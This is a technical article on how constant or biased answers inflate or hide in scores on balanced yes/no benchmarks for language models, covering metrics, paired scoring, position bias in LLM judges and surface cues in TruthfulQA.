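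Testers can also run a *dummy model*, a few lines of code that always return the same option, through the same software and questions. On MC1, a dummy that always picks the first option would score 100 percent and expose the fault before anyone tested a real model. On PIQA, it should get 910 right if the diagnosis of the BitNet log is correct. A random guesser would get exactly that number only about one time in 60, so if a real model's score matches the dummy's exactly, its raw output is worth checking. A second dummy should return empty replies or NaN. If the software gives it 50 percent instead of reporting that every answer is invalid, the code contains a default label.

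Slightly more complex dummies can expose weaknesses in the questions themselves. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could reach 79.6 percent on the multiple-choice version of the test without seeing the question. The test's makers responded with a version that has two options per question, similar in length and form where possible. They also found that models performed similarly on the old and new versions, so most had probably not been exploiting the weakness. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) runs a related check on real models by removing the question or replacing it with meaningless filler text. If a model scores just as well without the question, its score can't come from understanding the question.

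## Which measures reveal a constant answer and which do not

On a label-balanced test, a constant answer scores the same as coin flipping on several of the measures that researchers report besides accuracy. The table compares nine measures, all of which a tester can calculate from the recorded labels using the counts of true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN). N is the number of questions, and the last column shows typical values when N is 1,000.

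| Measure | Formula | Always Yes | Always No | Coin flipper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / N | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + TNR) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.667 | 0 | about 0.5 |
| Macro-F1 | average of the F1 for Yes and the F1 for No | 0.333 | 0.333 | about 0.5 |
| Matthews correlation (MCC) | (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0 by convention | 0 by convention | about 0 |
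| Cohen's kappa | (accuracy − a) / (1 − a), where a is the accuracy of a guesser with the same label rate | 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| Geometric mean | √(TPR × TNR) | 0 | 0 | about 0.5 |
| Floor | the lower of TPR and TNR | 0 | 0 | about 0.49 |
| Yes rate | (TP + FP) / N | 1 | 0 | about 0.5 |

On a balanced test, accuracy, balanced accuracy and kappa carry the same information. Balanced accuracy equals accuracy. Kappa corrects for the accuracy a random guesser would get by answering yes as often as the model does, but here that accuracy is always 0.5, so kappa equals 2 × accuracy − 1.

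Balanced accuracy and kappa are more useful on unbalanced tests. The compressed model that gave one answer to every BoolQ question scored 62.7 percent, but its balanced accuracy was 50 percent and its kappa 0. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025), a study of emotion recognition in speech, applies the same idea. Its baseline is a guesser that picks each label as often as the model does.

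The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures the correlation between the model's answers and the correct ones. A constant answer doesn't vary, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Both Burkert et al. and *M-ArtAgent* set the result to 0, which is also about the score random guessing gets.

The label rate, the floor and the geometric mean separate a constant answer from guessing most clearly. Only the label rate identifies a constant answer on its own, because a model that gets every question wrong also has a floor and a geometric mean of 0. But if accuracy is exactly 50 percent and the floor is 0, one per-label accuracy must be 1 and the other 0, so the answer is constant. Macro-F1 also separates a constant answer from guessing, but a constant answer scores 0.333, and so does a model that gets a third of each kind of question right.

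### F1 can favor a constant Yes

F1 combines *precision*, the share of the model's Yes answers that are right, with recall (the true positive rate). It ignores true negatives. A model that always answers Yes has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.667. A model that always answers No has no true positives, so its F1 is 0. The two scores swap if the tester treats No as the positive label.

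On balanced data, random guessing by coin flip gets an F1 of only about 0.5. *MoVa* (2025), a study of how well models classify moral values in text, derives a more general result. If r is the share of questions whose correct answer is Yes, a random guesser that answers Yes at that same rate has precision, recall and F1 all equal to r. In one of the study's tasks r was 0.19, so this guesser would have an F1 of 0.19, while always answering Yes would give 2r / (1 + r), or 0.32.

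F1 can also rank a constant Yes above systems with some ability. *M-ArtAgent* compared programs that judge whether one artist influenced another, using 1,000 pairs with an influence and 1,000 without. Always answering Yes had an F1 of 66.7 percent. Two image-based programs, CLIP-Art and Siamese Art, scored 65.6 and 61.7 percent, and the paper marks both as below the constant answer. TransE, which used a network of links between artists, scored 62.8 percent. But TransE was right on 71 percent of the pairs with an influence and 45 percent of the pairs without, for a balanced accuracy of 58 percent, compared with 50 percent for always answering Yes.

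According to the paper, a method that can't beat always answering Yes does not really discriminate between the pairs. This is true for balanced accuracy but not for F1. F1 still rewarded a lean toward Yes after the test was balanced, although the paper says balancing prevented this.

### Three medical runs near 50 percent

*CARE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict which intensive-care patients would get worse within 12 hours. The test included 500 patients who got worse and 500 who did not. The table shows three runs with nearly the same balanced accuracy. The first used only the opening step of the paper's own system, which sorts patients by fixed rules. In the other two, a model read the patient's data and answered immediately.

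| Run | TPR | TNR | Yes rate | Balanced accuracy | Geometric mean | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening step only | 0.988 | 0.002 | 0.993 | 0.495 | 0.044 | −0.060 |
| LLaDA2.1-Flash | 0.939 | 0.069 | 0.935 | 0.504 | 0.255 | 0.016 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.380 | 0.600 | 0.390 | 0.490 | 0.478 | −0.020 |

The geometric mean separates the nearly constant first run from the much more varied third one, while their balanced accuracies differ by only half a point. The MCC is misleading here because the first run's value of −0.060, three times as far below zero as Qwen's −0.020, depends on just seven No answers, of which one was right. Seven No answers placed at random would include at most one right answer about one time in 16.

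The reason is easier to see in another form of the MCC, which holds on a balanced test with a Yes rate of q:

MCC = (TPR + TNR − 1) / (2√(q(1 − q)))

The numerator equals kappa. The denominator is 1 when q is 0.5 and shrinks toward 0 as the answers become constant, which magnifies small differences. In the first run the denominator is about 0.17, so a numerator of −0.01 gives a value of −0.06.

A higher geometric mean doesn't always reflect better judgment about individual cases. With GPT-OSS as the local model, Liu and colleagues' system had a geometric mean of 0.520 without two of its four steps and 0.546 with all four. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.541 to 0.546, so most of the gain in geometric mean came from dividing the errors more evenly between the labels.

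### How much an exact half proves

A constant answer always gets exactly half of the questions right on a balanced test. Guessing by coin flip does so with a probability of about √(2/(πN)) on N questions, which is 5.6 percent for 200 questions and 2.5 percent for 1,000.

A model that always gives the same answer is about 40 times as likely as one that guesses at random to get exactly 500 of 1,000 balanced questions right. If a tester initially thought guessing was ten times as likely as a constant answer, a score of exactly 500 should lead them to think a constant answer is about four times as likely as guessing. A partly informed model can also score 500 by luck, so the tester still needs to check the label rate.

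This reasoning requires the exact number of correct answers. On 1,000 questions, a coin flipper's score rounds to 50 percent about a quarter of the time. On 10,000 questions, about ten different counts round to 50.0 percent, and a coin flipper gets one of them about 8 percent of the time.

Results on balanced parts of a test provide much stronger evidence. On the grammar test of Burkert and colleagues, a constant answer would score exactly 50 percent in all 30 languages, while random guessing would do so in two or three on average.

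The usual standard error is wrong for a constant answer. Testers commonly calculate it as √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / N), which gives 1.6 points for a score of 50 percent on 1,000 questions and suggests that a new set of questions could easily produce 48 or 52 percent. But a constant answer would score exactly 50 percent on any new balanced set. The usual formula assumes that the number of Yes-questions varies from one set to the next, while a balanced test fixes it. The standard error for a balanced test is

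√([TPR(1 − TPR) + TNR(1 − TNR)] / 2N)

On a balanced test of about 1,000 questions, the standard deviation of the score is 1.6 points for a model that guesses at random and 0 for one that always gives the same answer. For a model that gets 98 percent of the Yes-questions and 2 percent of the No-questions right, it is 0.4 points. Scores that stay within half a point of 50 across several such tests therefore vary too little for random guessing and suggest a nearly constant answer.

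### The ceiling on a model that leans

A model that favors one label without always giving it can score above 50 percent, but its label rate limits how far. Suppose it answers Yes to 900 of 1,000 balanced questions. Only 500 questions have Yes as the correct answer, so at most 500 of its Yes answers can be right. Even if all 100 of its No answers are right as well, it gets 600 questions right, or 60 percent. Guo and Yuan state the general rule for a label rate of q:

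accuracy ≤ 0.5 + min(q, 1 − q)

On balanced data, the highest possible accuracy is 80 percent for a model that answers Yes 70 percent of the time, 55 percent at a Yes rate of 95 percent, and 50 percent for a constant answer. A high Yes rate also limits how low the accuracy can be. If a model answers Yes to 900 of 1,000 questions, at least 400 of those answers must be correct because only 500 questions have the answer No, so the model can't score below 40 percent.

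One of the grades in their study of label words, "hard collapse", therefore has a redundant condition. It requires a model to give one label at least 95 percent of the time and to have an accuracy of at most 55 percent, but any model that meets the first condition also meets the second.

Comparing a model's accuracy with its ceiling helps show whether its rarer answers are informative. Guo and Yuan call a lean "functional" when accuracy is within five points of the ceiling. For example, a model might answer Yes 70 percent of the time and score 78 percent. It answers No to 300 of 1,000 questions and is right on 290 of them. It seems to tell the two kinds of question apart well but to need too much evidence before it answers No.

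### The checks in ChaosBench-Logic v2

Thomas applies several of these measures together in ChaosBench-Logic v2, the test about chaotic systems. The main score is the MCC, both for the whole test and averaged over 11 types of question, so that the largest type doesn't dominate. Thomas also flags a model for any of four problems:

- Its True rate is more than 10 points from the correct share of 49.5 percent.
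- Its TPR and TNR differ by more than 0.3.
- More than 0.5 percent of its replies contain no readable label.
- Its MCC is below 0.30 on questions that reword or slightly alter other questions.

| Model | Accuracy | TPR | TNR | True rate | MCC | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.8% | 0.72 | 0.87 | 42.5% | 0.601 | none |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 73.8% | 0.68 | 0.79 | 44.4% | 0.478 | rewording |
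| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 60.2% | 0.32 | 0.88 | 21.6% | 0.240 | True rate, TPR and TNR, rewording |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 0.67 | 0.55 | 56.2% | 0.228 | unreadable replies, rewording |

The checks correctly identify LLaMA 3.1-8B as the model with a strong lean, but two of its three flags measure the same thing. On a balanced test, the distance of the True rate from 50 percent is always half the difference between TPR and TNR. A model with a difference of more than 0.3 therefore has a True rate more than 15 points from 50 percent, which is already over the 10-point limit.

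LLaMA answered True only 21.6 percent of the time, so it could have scored at most about 72 percent. Its lean toward False therefore accounts for about 28 of the 40 points it lost, and the other 12 came from answering True to the wrong questions.

Thomas chose the MCC as the main score partly because it "penalizes prior collapse", meaning a strong lean toward one label. A lean limits the MCC because it limits accuracy. But between two models with the same balanced accuracy, the MCC is higher for the one that leans more, because the lean makes the MCC's denominator smaller. In the table, Mistral has a higher balanced accuracy than LLaMA (0.613 against 0.599), yet LLaMA has the higher MCC. Without its lean, LLaMA's MCC would have been about 0.20 at the same balanced accuracy.

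LLaMA's balanced accuracy of 0.60 is practically the same as its accuracy of 60.2 percent, although Thomas also writes that only the balanced figure correctly shows near-chance performance. The MCC of 0.24 looks worse mainly because guessing scores 0 on MCC and 50 percent on accuracy.

### The floor and 29 models

Hasan and colleagues proposed the floor as a simple addition to accuracy in yes/no tests of reasoning. Their test of probability words has two kinds of question whose answer is Yes (affirmative questions about valid inferences and negated questions about invalid ones) and two kinds whose answer is No. They average a model's accuracies on the two Yes kinds, do the same for the two No kinds, and take the lower average. Averaging the accuracies in this way keeps the more numerous valid inferences from dominating the result.

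The table ranks all 29 models by floor. The last column is accuracy on Yes-questions minus accuracy on No-questions, so a positive number means the model did better when the correct answer was Yes.

| Rank | Model | Overall accuracy | Floor | Yes minus No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemma 4 31B | 81.8% | 0.675 | −0.20 |
| 2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.1% | 0.642 | +0.10 |
| 3 | Gemma 4 12B | 76.4% | 0.614 | −0.13 |
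| 4 | Qwen3 32B | 71.8% | 0.594 | −0.17 |
| 5 | Gemma 3 27B | 64.8% | 0.591 | +0.03 |
| 6 | gpt-oss-20b | 73.7% | 0.586 | −0.23 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.6% | 0.570 | −0.25 |
| 8 | gpt-oss-120b | 72.4% | 0.526 | −0.32 |
| 9 | Gemma 3 12B | 61.5% | 0.518 | −0.02 |
| 10 | Gemma 4 E4B | 60.8% | 0.473 | −0.19 |
| 11 | Llama 3.1 8B | 46.3% | 0.469 | +0.03 |
| 12 | GPT-5.4-mini | 65.6% | 0.455 | −0.34 |
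| 13 | Aya Expanse 32B | 62.4% | 0.416 | +0.26 |
| 14 | Gemma 3 270M | 50.0% | 0.413 | +0.16 |
| 15 | Gemma 3 4B | 52.9% | 0.403 | +0.19 |
| 16 | Qwen3 8B | 59.9% | 0.398 | +0.28 |
| 17 | Qwen3 14B | 60.5% | 0.377 | −0.39 |
| 18 | Aya Expanse 8B | 58.6% | 0.346 | +0.34 |
| 19 | Mistral 7B | 53.5% | 0.298 | +0.42 |
| 20 | Granite 3.2 8B | 60.7% | 0.287 | −0.60 |
| 21 | Qwen3 4B | 56.9% | 0.274 | −0.57 |
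| 22 | Llama 3.2 3B | 46.7% | 0.254 | −0.51 |
| 23 | Gemma 4 E2B | 59.0% | 0.233 | −0.66 |
| 24 | DeepSeek-R1 32B | 55.6% | 0.218 | +0.73 |
| 25 | Qwen3 1.7B | 51.7% | 0.212 | +0.53 |
| 26 | Gemma 3 1B | 53.7% | 0.133 | +0.74 |
| 27 | Qwen3 0.6B | 54.8% | 0.095 | +0.84 |
| 28 | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 47.7% | 0.074 | +0.82 |
| 29 | DeepSeek-R1 7B | 20.2% | 0.001 | +0.39 |

Only nine models had a floor above 0.5. The measure is useful for models like Qwen3 0.6B, which answered Yes to nearly everything and so got about 94 percent of the Yes-questions right but only 9.5 percent of the No-questions. Its overall accuracy was 54.8 percent, which could be mistaken for a small but real advantage over guessing. When the four kinds of question count equally, its accuracy falls to 51.6 percent.

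The "competence floor" used by Hasan and colleagues reflects lean as well as ability, because the lower of two numbers equals their average minus half the gap between them. GPT-5.4-mini ranks below Gemma 3 12B on the floor, although its average over the four kinds of question is higher (62.7 percent against 52.6 percent). GPT-5.4-mini leaned toward No, while Gemma did almost equally poorly on both labels. The same arithmetic partly explains the strong negative correlation (−0.82) that the researchers found between a model's floor and the size of its lean.

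Much of the difficulty for the best models came from negated questions. When only affirmative questions are counted, the floor rises from 0.675 to 0.977 for Gemma 4 31B and from 0.570 to 0.870 for Claude Opus 4.7. Only ten models have a floor above 0.5 on these questions, and Qwen3 0.6B falls to 0.030. The weak models therefore lean toward one answer even without negation, but the full ranking greatly understates how well the strongest models handle plainly worded inferences.

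Hasan and colleagues also checked whether debatable logic was responsible. Nine models still exceeded 0.5 without two inferences that a reasonable person could dispute, and ten did with only the safest inferences. Unreadable replies matter more for individual models. Llama 3.1 8B gave no readable label in 14.3 percent of its replies, which count as wrong. If those replies were spread evenly over the questions, leaving them out would raise its floor from 0.469 to about 0.55.

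A floor just below 0.5 is also consistent with guessing. A model that answers by coin flip rarely has exactly the same accuracy on both labels, and the floor is the lower of the two. On a test of 100 balanced questions, the average floor for guessing is about 0.46, and the chance that both accuracies exceed 0.5 is less than a quarter.

### Balanced accuracy for choosing a judge

Balanced accuracy can't tell a constant answer from guessing, but for some purposes that doesn't matter. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing an automatic judge, such as a language model that decides whether a chatbot's reply breaks a safety rule. Developers use a judge to estimate how often each of several chatbots breaks the rule. If a chatbot's true rate is x, the judge reports a rate of

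TPR × x + (1 − TNR) × (1 − x)

The difference between two chatbots' reported rates equals the difference between their true rates times *Youden's J*, which is the judge's TPR + TNR − 1. A perfect judge has a J of 1, so the reported difference equals the true one. A judge that always answers Yes and one that flips a coin both have a J of 0, so neither can show a difference between chatbots. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges in the same order.

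Judges are often tested on sets with few violations, where accuracy can be higher for the worse judge. Collot and colleagues describe a set of 1,000 replies with 83 violations. Judge A caught 76 percent of the violations and cleared 85 percent of the acceptable replies, while Judge B caught 57 percent and cleared 92 percent. Judge B had the higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), F1 and macro-F1, but Judge A had the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). If two chatbots broke the rule in 10 and 20 percent of replies, Judge A would on average report 6.1 points of the 10-point gap and Judge B would report 4.9.

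The researchers also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking five chatbots in 75.2 percent of the choices, compared with 70.7 percent for macro-F1, 67.5 percent for accuracy and 61.7 percent for F1. The simulation drew each judge's TPR and false-alarm rate evenly from 0 to 1, which made many of the judges worse than guessing. Developers usually choose among judges that are better and more alike, and the advantage of balanced accuracy may be different for those.

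The argument also ignores random noise in the reported rates, which matters in the paper's second example. One judge caught 25 percent of violations and correctly passed 97.5 percent of acceptable replies, while the other caught 20 percent of violations and flagged no acceptable replies. Collot and colleagues prefer the first because its J is 0.225, against 0.20 for the second. Suppose each judge reads 1,000 replies from each of two chatbots with true violation rates of 10 and 20 percent. The first judge would report an average gap of 2.25 percentage points with a standard error of 1.05, and the second a gap of 2.0 points with a standard error of 0.76. The second judge would therefore detect the difference more reliably, despite its lower balanced accuracy.

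Balanced accuracy is still a better default than accuracy or F1 when violations are rare, though it offers no advantage over accuracy on a balanced test set. Collot and colleagues advise looking at the full counts as well, and warn that the method assumes a judge errs at the same rates for every chatbot. A judge that favors replies from its own family of models would break that assumption.

### What to check when a score is near 50 percent

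1. Count how often each label is correct in the test set, and count the unreadable replies separately for each label.
2. Calculate the label rate. If it is 0 or 100 percent, the answer is constant, and the raw output should show whether the model or the scoring software produced it.
3. If the label rate is far from 50 percent, compare accuracy with the ceiling of 0.5 + min(q, 1 − q). A score close to the ceiling means that the model's rarer answers are mostly right.
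4. Calculate TPR and TNR. If both are near 0.5, run the test again or compare subjects to distinguish guessing from consistent mistakes.
5. If the label log-odds are available, calculate their AUC to find out whether the model ranks the questions correctly despite its labels.

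## How paired questions deny credit to a constant answer

Testers can also use *paired scoring*, which gives a constant answer no credit. They write the questions in matched pairs, with Yes correct for one and No for the other, and give credit only when a model gets both right.

For example, one question in a pair might be whether water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain than at sea level, and the other whether it boils at a higher temperature there. The correct answers are Yes and No.

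| Answer to "lower?" | Answer to "higher?" | Accuracy on the pair | Paired credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 100% | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 50% | 0 |
| No | No | 50% | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0% | 0 |

A model that always gives the same answer gets exactly one question right in every pair, so its accuracy is 50 percent and its paired score, the share of pairs with both answers right, is 0. A coin flipper gets each question right half the time and both right in 25 percent of pairs. If a model's two answers are independent, its paired score is on average its true positive rate (TPR) times its true negative rate (TNR). With a TPR of 0.8 and a TNR of 0.6, the paired score is 48 percent, while accuracy is 70 percent.

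Matched questions are very similar, so a model's answers to them usually aren't independent. Let R be the share of pairs with both answers right and W the share with both wrong. In the other pairs exactly one answer is right, so accuracy is R + (1 − R − W)/2. On matched pairs accuracy is also (TPR + TNR)/2, which gives

R − W = TPR + TNR − 1

The paired score R is therefore at least TPR + TNR − 1. It also can't exceed the lower of the two per-label accuracies (the floor), because a pair counts as correct only if both answers are right. In the example, R must lie between 40 and 60 percent.

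Paired scoring also reveals a failure that doesn't show up in the Yes rate. Suppose a test has equal numbers of physics and biology questions, and a model answers Yes to every physics question and No to every biology question. Its Yes rate is 50 percent and both per-label accuracies are 0.5, as with coin flipping. But both questions in a pair are about the same subject, so the model gives them the same answer and its paired score is 0.

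Tests of this kind were in use by the early 2020s. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets, which make small edits to existing test questions, usually changing the correct answer. Com2Sense (2021) pairs similar statements about everyday life, one true and one false, and reports how often a model judges both correctly. MME (2023), a test for models that accept images, has two questions about each image, one whose correct answer is Yes and one whose correct answer is No. Its stricter score gives credit for an image only when both answers are right.

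### Clinical notes with and without an error

*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) applies paired scoring to tests of whether models can find mistakes in medical notes. The two notes in a pair differ by one sentence, which is correct in one note and contains an error, such as a wrong diagnosis, in the other. The model reads one note at a time, quotes its evidence and states whether the note contains an error.

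The study tested 15 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on 680 pairs of notes from four test sets, two in English, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. Each model received a neutral prompt and a conservative one, which told it to prefer "no error" when the evidence was unclear. It answered each prompt once with random sampling and once without.

The table shows results for seven of the models, averaged over all test sets and settings. The TPR is the share of erroneous notes the model flagged, and the TNR is the share of correct notes it passed.

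| Model | TPR | TNR | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | 69.4% | 51.4% | 28.0% |
| UltraMedical 70B | 47.0% | 73.5% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 63.6% | 51.4% | 20.0% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 83.5% | 27.8% | 17.0% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 85.2% | 21.0% | 10.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% | 10.9% | 7.1% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 94.2% | 7.2% | 4.6% |

Only the top two of the 15 models scored above the 25 percent expected from coin flipping. Most of the others usually failed by flagging both notes. The two UltraMedical models, which have extra medical training, more often flagged neither.

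One model, Gemma 3-4B, gave a constant answer with the neutral prompt, reporting an error in all 208 notes of the smaller English set. Its F1 was 0.667, the score for always answering Yes on any balanced test, and its paired score was 0.

F1 and the paired score can rank models in opposite orders. On the largest set, the three models with the highest F1 had the three lowest paired scores, between 4.5 and 5.9 percent. Gemma 3-4B, which flagged nearly everything, had an average F1 of 0.68 there and a paired score of 5.5 percent. GPT-5 mini, the only commercial model in the study, had an F1 of 0.66 and a paired score of 42.3 percent.

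Balanced accuracy, like paired evaluation, clearly separates these two models (about 0.51 for Gemma and 0.69 for GPT-5 mini), and the share of notes each model flags reveals systematic bias. Zhang and Beheshti therefore go too far in calling paired evaluation "the only way to separate discriminative ability from systematic bias" on tasks this difficult.

A model can also score below 25 percent on pairs and still tell the notes apart better than a coin flipper. On the smaller English set, Qwen 3-4B got both notes right in 13.2 percent of pairs. Its TPR and TNR add up to 1.10 on average, so by the formula above it got both wrong in only about 3 percent. A coin flipper would get both wrong as often as both right. Qwen could therefore tell some of the notes apart, but it flagged so many that it rarely got both notes in a pair right.

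The paired score was below TPR × TNR for all 60 combinations of model and test set, by 27 percent on average. This isn't surprising, since the notes in a pair share all but one sentence, and anything else in the text that leads a model to flag a note appears in both.

Changing the prompt could reverse which answer a model gave more often without making it more accurate. On the Chinese notes, with random sampling off, Qwen 3-8B flagged 69 percent of them under the neutral prompt and 4.5 percent under the conservative one, but its balanced accuracy was close to 0.5 both times. The prompt can also help a great deal. On the smaller English set, Llama 3.1-70B's paired score ranged from 9.0 to 45.2 percent across the four settings and was lowest when the model flagged nearly every note.

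The quoted evidence suggests that the models often found the relevant sentence but couldn't judge whether it was wrong. Among the pairs in the largest set where a model flagged both notes, it quoted the erroneous sentence from the erroneous note 69 percent of the time on average, compared with 12.6 percent for a sentence picked at random. In 38 percent of these pairs, the model also quoted the corresponding sentence from the correct note and called that wrong too. The models may have found the relevant sentence partly because a sentence that states a diagnosis is an obvious one to quote in any note.

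### Judges that prefer a position

A language model that judges which of two texts is better may favor whichever comes first. Showing it each pair in both orders reveals this bias. If essay X is better than essay Y, the correct answer is "first" when X comes first and "second" when Y does, so the two orders form a pair of questions with opposite correct answers. A judge that always picks the first text chooses X in one order and Y in the other, and therefore scores 50 percent.

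Position preferences are still common, and some are strong. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini picked the same position in both orders for 78.7 percent of the pairs in one set of long texts, so it could be right in only one order for each of those pairs. Even if it judged every other pair perfectly, its accuracy over both orders would be at most 61 percent.

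A rate near 50 percent is harder to interpret. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs each. When the judges had to choose a winner, GPT-OSS-120B picked the same position twice in 24 percent of pairs and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53 percent. A judge choosing at random would do so in 50 percent, so DeepSeek's figure could come from a preference for one position or from near-random choices.

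Counting how often the judge picked each position helps show whether it favors one or chooses at random, because random choices would fall about equally on both. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports these counts for summary comparisons in which the verdict depended on the order.

| Judge | Order-dependent comparisons | First text both times | Second text both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 |
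| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 |

Claude Haiku 4.5's inconsistent verdicts came almost entirely from a bias toward the second text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a much weaker bias. The other comparisons in each row fit neither pattern.

Small models can give nearly constant answers even when the comparison is simple. In *Do Evidence-Reading Diagnostics Improve Interface Selection in Small LLM Recommenders?*, Chen and Li (2026) gave models the number of users who supported each of two items and asked which had more, or whether the two were tied. Qwen3-4B picked the first item in 95.0 percent of the 258 cases and Gemma-3-4B did so in 79.1 percent. Gemma didn't identify any of the 54 ties.

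Larger models and those that reason before answering generally do better. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far 21 judges deviated from picking each position half the time. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B, which therefore picked one position about 69 percent of the time. A gap near zero doesn't prove that a judge is good, since picking at random would also produce one.

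The direction of the preference depends on the model. In *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), a test of judges that compare voice recordings, Qwen2.5-Omni favored the first recording and SpeechJudge the second. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found similar differences when a judge picks a score from a list of five. They rotated the list so that each score appeared equally often in each position, so a judge with no preference would pick each position 20 percent of the time. On a set of news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B picked the first position 27.8 percent of the time and Gemma-3-27B picked the last 31.4 percent of the time.

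*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that position bias appeared mostly when the two texts were similar in quality, which is what a fixed offset toward one position would produce.

Testers also have to decide how to count inconsistent verdicts. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) counts a win only when the judge picks the same answer in both orders, and a tie otherwise. Under this rule, a judge that always picks the first answer would produce only ties, which could make the two systems look equally good. Testers can avoid this by reporting inconsistent verdicts separately from real ties. Because ParaPairAudioBench has correct answers, it can also use paired scoring, which measures how often a judge is both consistent and right.

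### A preference that a flipped question can miss

Moral dilemmas have no answer key, but testers can still check whether a model is consistent. As with Braun's "agree" and "disagree" questions, a consistent model should answer Yes half the time when asked both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", whatever its moral views.

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials of this kind on ten frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The trials covered 20 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save others, and Huang tested most of the models at several reasoning settings.

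A Yes answer combines the word "yes", a position in the prompt (first, if the prompt says "yes or no") and an affirmative verdict. Any of these could cause a model to answer Yes too often or too rarely. Huang separated them by *crossing* the features of the question, or testing every combination of them.

One test combined each of two verbs, "approve" and "oppose", with each of two orders, "yes or no" and "no or yes". Huang reports the results on a scale from −1 (always No) to +1 (always Yes), which equals 2 × (Yes rate) − 1. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when "yes" came first, a Yes rate of about 4 or 5 percent, and about −0.49 when "no" came first, a Yes rate of about 25 percent. The average of the two scores, −0.70, is the effect that remains when the order is balanced, which Huang calls the word effect. Half the difference between them, −0.21, is the effect of position.

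This crossing can't separate a preference for the word "yes" from a preference for the affirmative verdict, because "yes" always expresses that verdict. Huang therefore ran another crossing with letters as the answers, using instructions such as "A" for yes or "B" for no. Varying the verb, the letter that meant yes and the order of the options gave eight versions of each question. Across all eight, a preference for a letter or a position cancels out. If the model still gives the affirmative verdict more than half the time, Huang calls the excess *verdict attachment*.

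The next table shows Huang's figures, converted to percentages, for three models with reasoning off. A consistent model would have 50 percent in every column.

| Model | Yes rate, "yes" first | Yes rate, both orders | Affirmative rate, letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 4% | 15% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13% | 30% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 46% | 48% | 71% |

An ordinary flipped-question check would show a severe bias in the two Claude models and almost none in GPT-5.6-Luna. When the models answered with letters, the two Claude models gave the affirmative verdict close to 50 percent of the time, while Luna gave it 71 percent of the time, a verdict attachment of +0.42.

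Luna can pass the ordinary check because that check measures only the combined effect of the word and the verdict. A preference for affirming would normally raise the Yes rate for both "approve" and "oppose", and the check would detect it. But a preference against the word "yes" could cancel out that increase. Or the preference for affirming may arise only when the model has to express its verdict as a letter. The ordinary check can't distinguish these explanations.

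Luna's verdict attachment also appeared with other labels, including 1 and 2 (+0.38) and plus and minus signs (+0.39). With the letter labels, it fell to +0.22 when Luna reasoned at high effort.

However, the result depended heavily on how Huang reversed the question. In a follow-up, Huang asked about one course of action and then about the alternative, instead of changing "approve" to "oppose". Luna's verdict attachment with letters fell to +0.13, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Its word effect in the yes/no version moved from −0.03 to −0.29, so Luna would no longer have passed the ordinary check so easily. The figure of +0.42 may therefore not hold for other ways of asking.

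Someone with no firm view could also honestly answer No to both questions, because not approving of something isn't the same as opposing it. When the models answered in their own words, two other models read the replies and both found a clear choice in 97.5 percent of them. That is only weak evidence against neutrality, because at least one version of the prompt told the models they had to decide.

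A model can also pass because it strongly favors one side of most dilemmas in the test. Gemini 3 Flash showed almost no bias overall, but only three of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis were closely balanced for it. Huang's fitted model suggests that Gemini has sizable word and position preferences, which would affect its answers to more closely balanced dilemmas.

### Surface cues in TruthfulQA

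Matched pairs and swapped orders remove the reward for always choosing one label or position, but a judge can still be rewarded for following a rule based on the text itself. If true answers tend to contain the word "not", a judge that always picks the answer with "not" in it will choose the same answer in both orders and often be right.

TruthfulQA has this weakness even in its newer two-answer version. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier to label each of its 1,580 answers as true or false without seeing the questions. The classifier used six features:

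- whether the answer opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges
- how many words it has
- the average length of its tokens
- how varied its vocabulary is

The classifier labeled 68.9 percent of the answers correctly, with an AUC of 0.715. Both answers to a question were always in the same part of the data, so the classifier was never trained on one and tested on the other. The number of negations mattered most, and removing it lowered accuracy to 62.5 percent.

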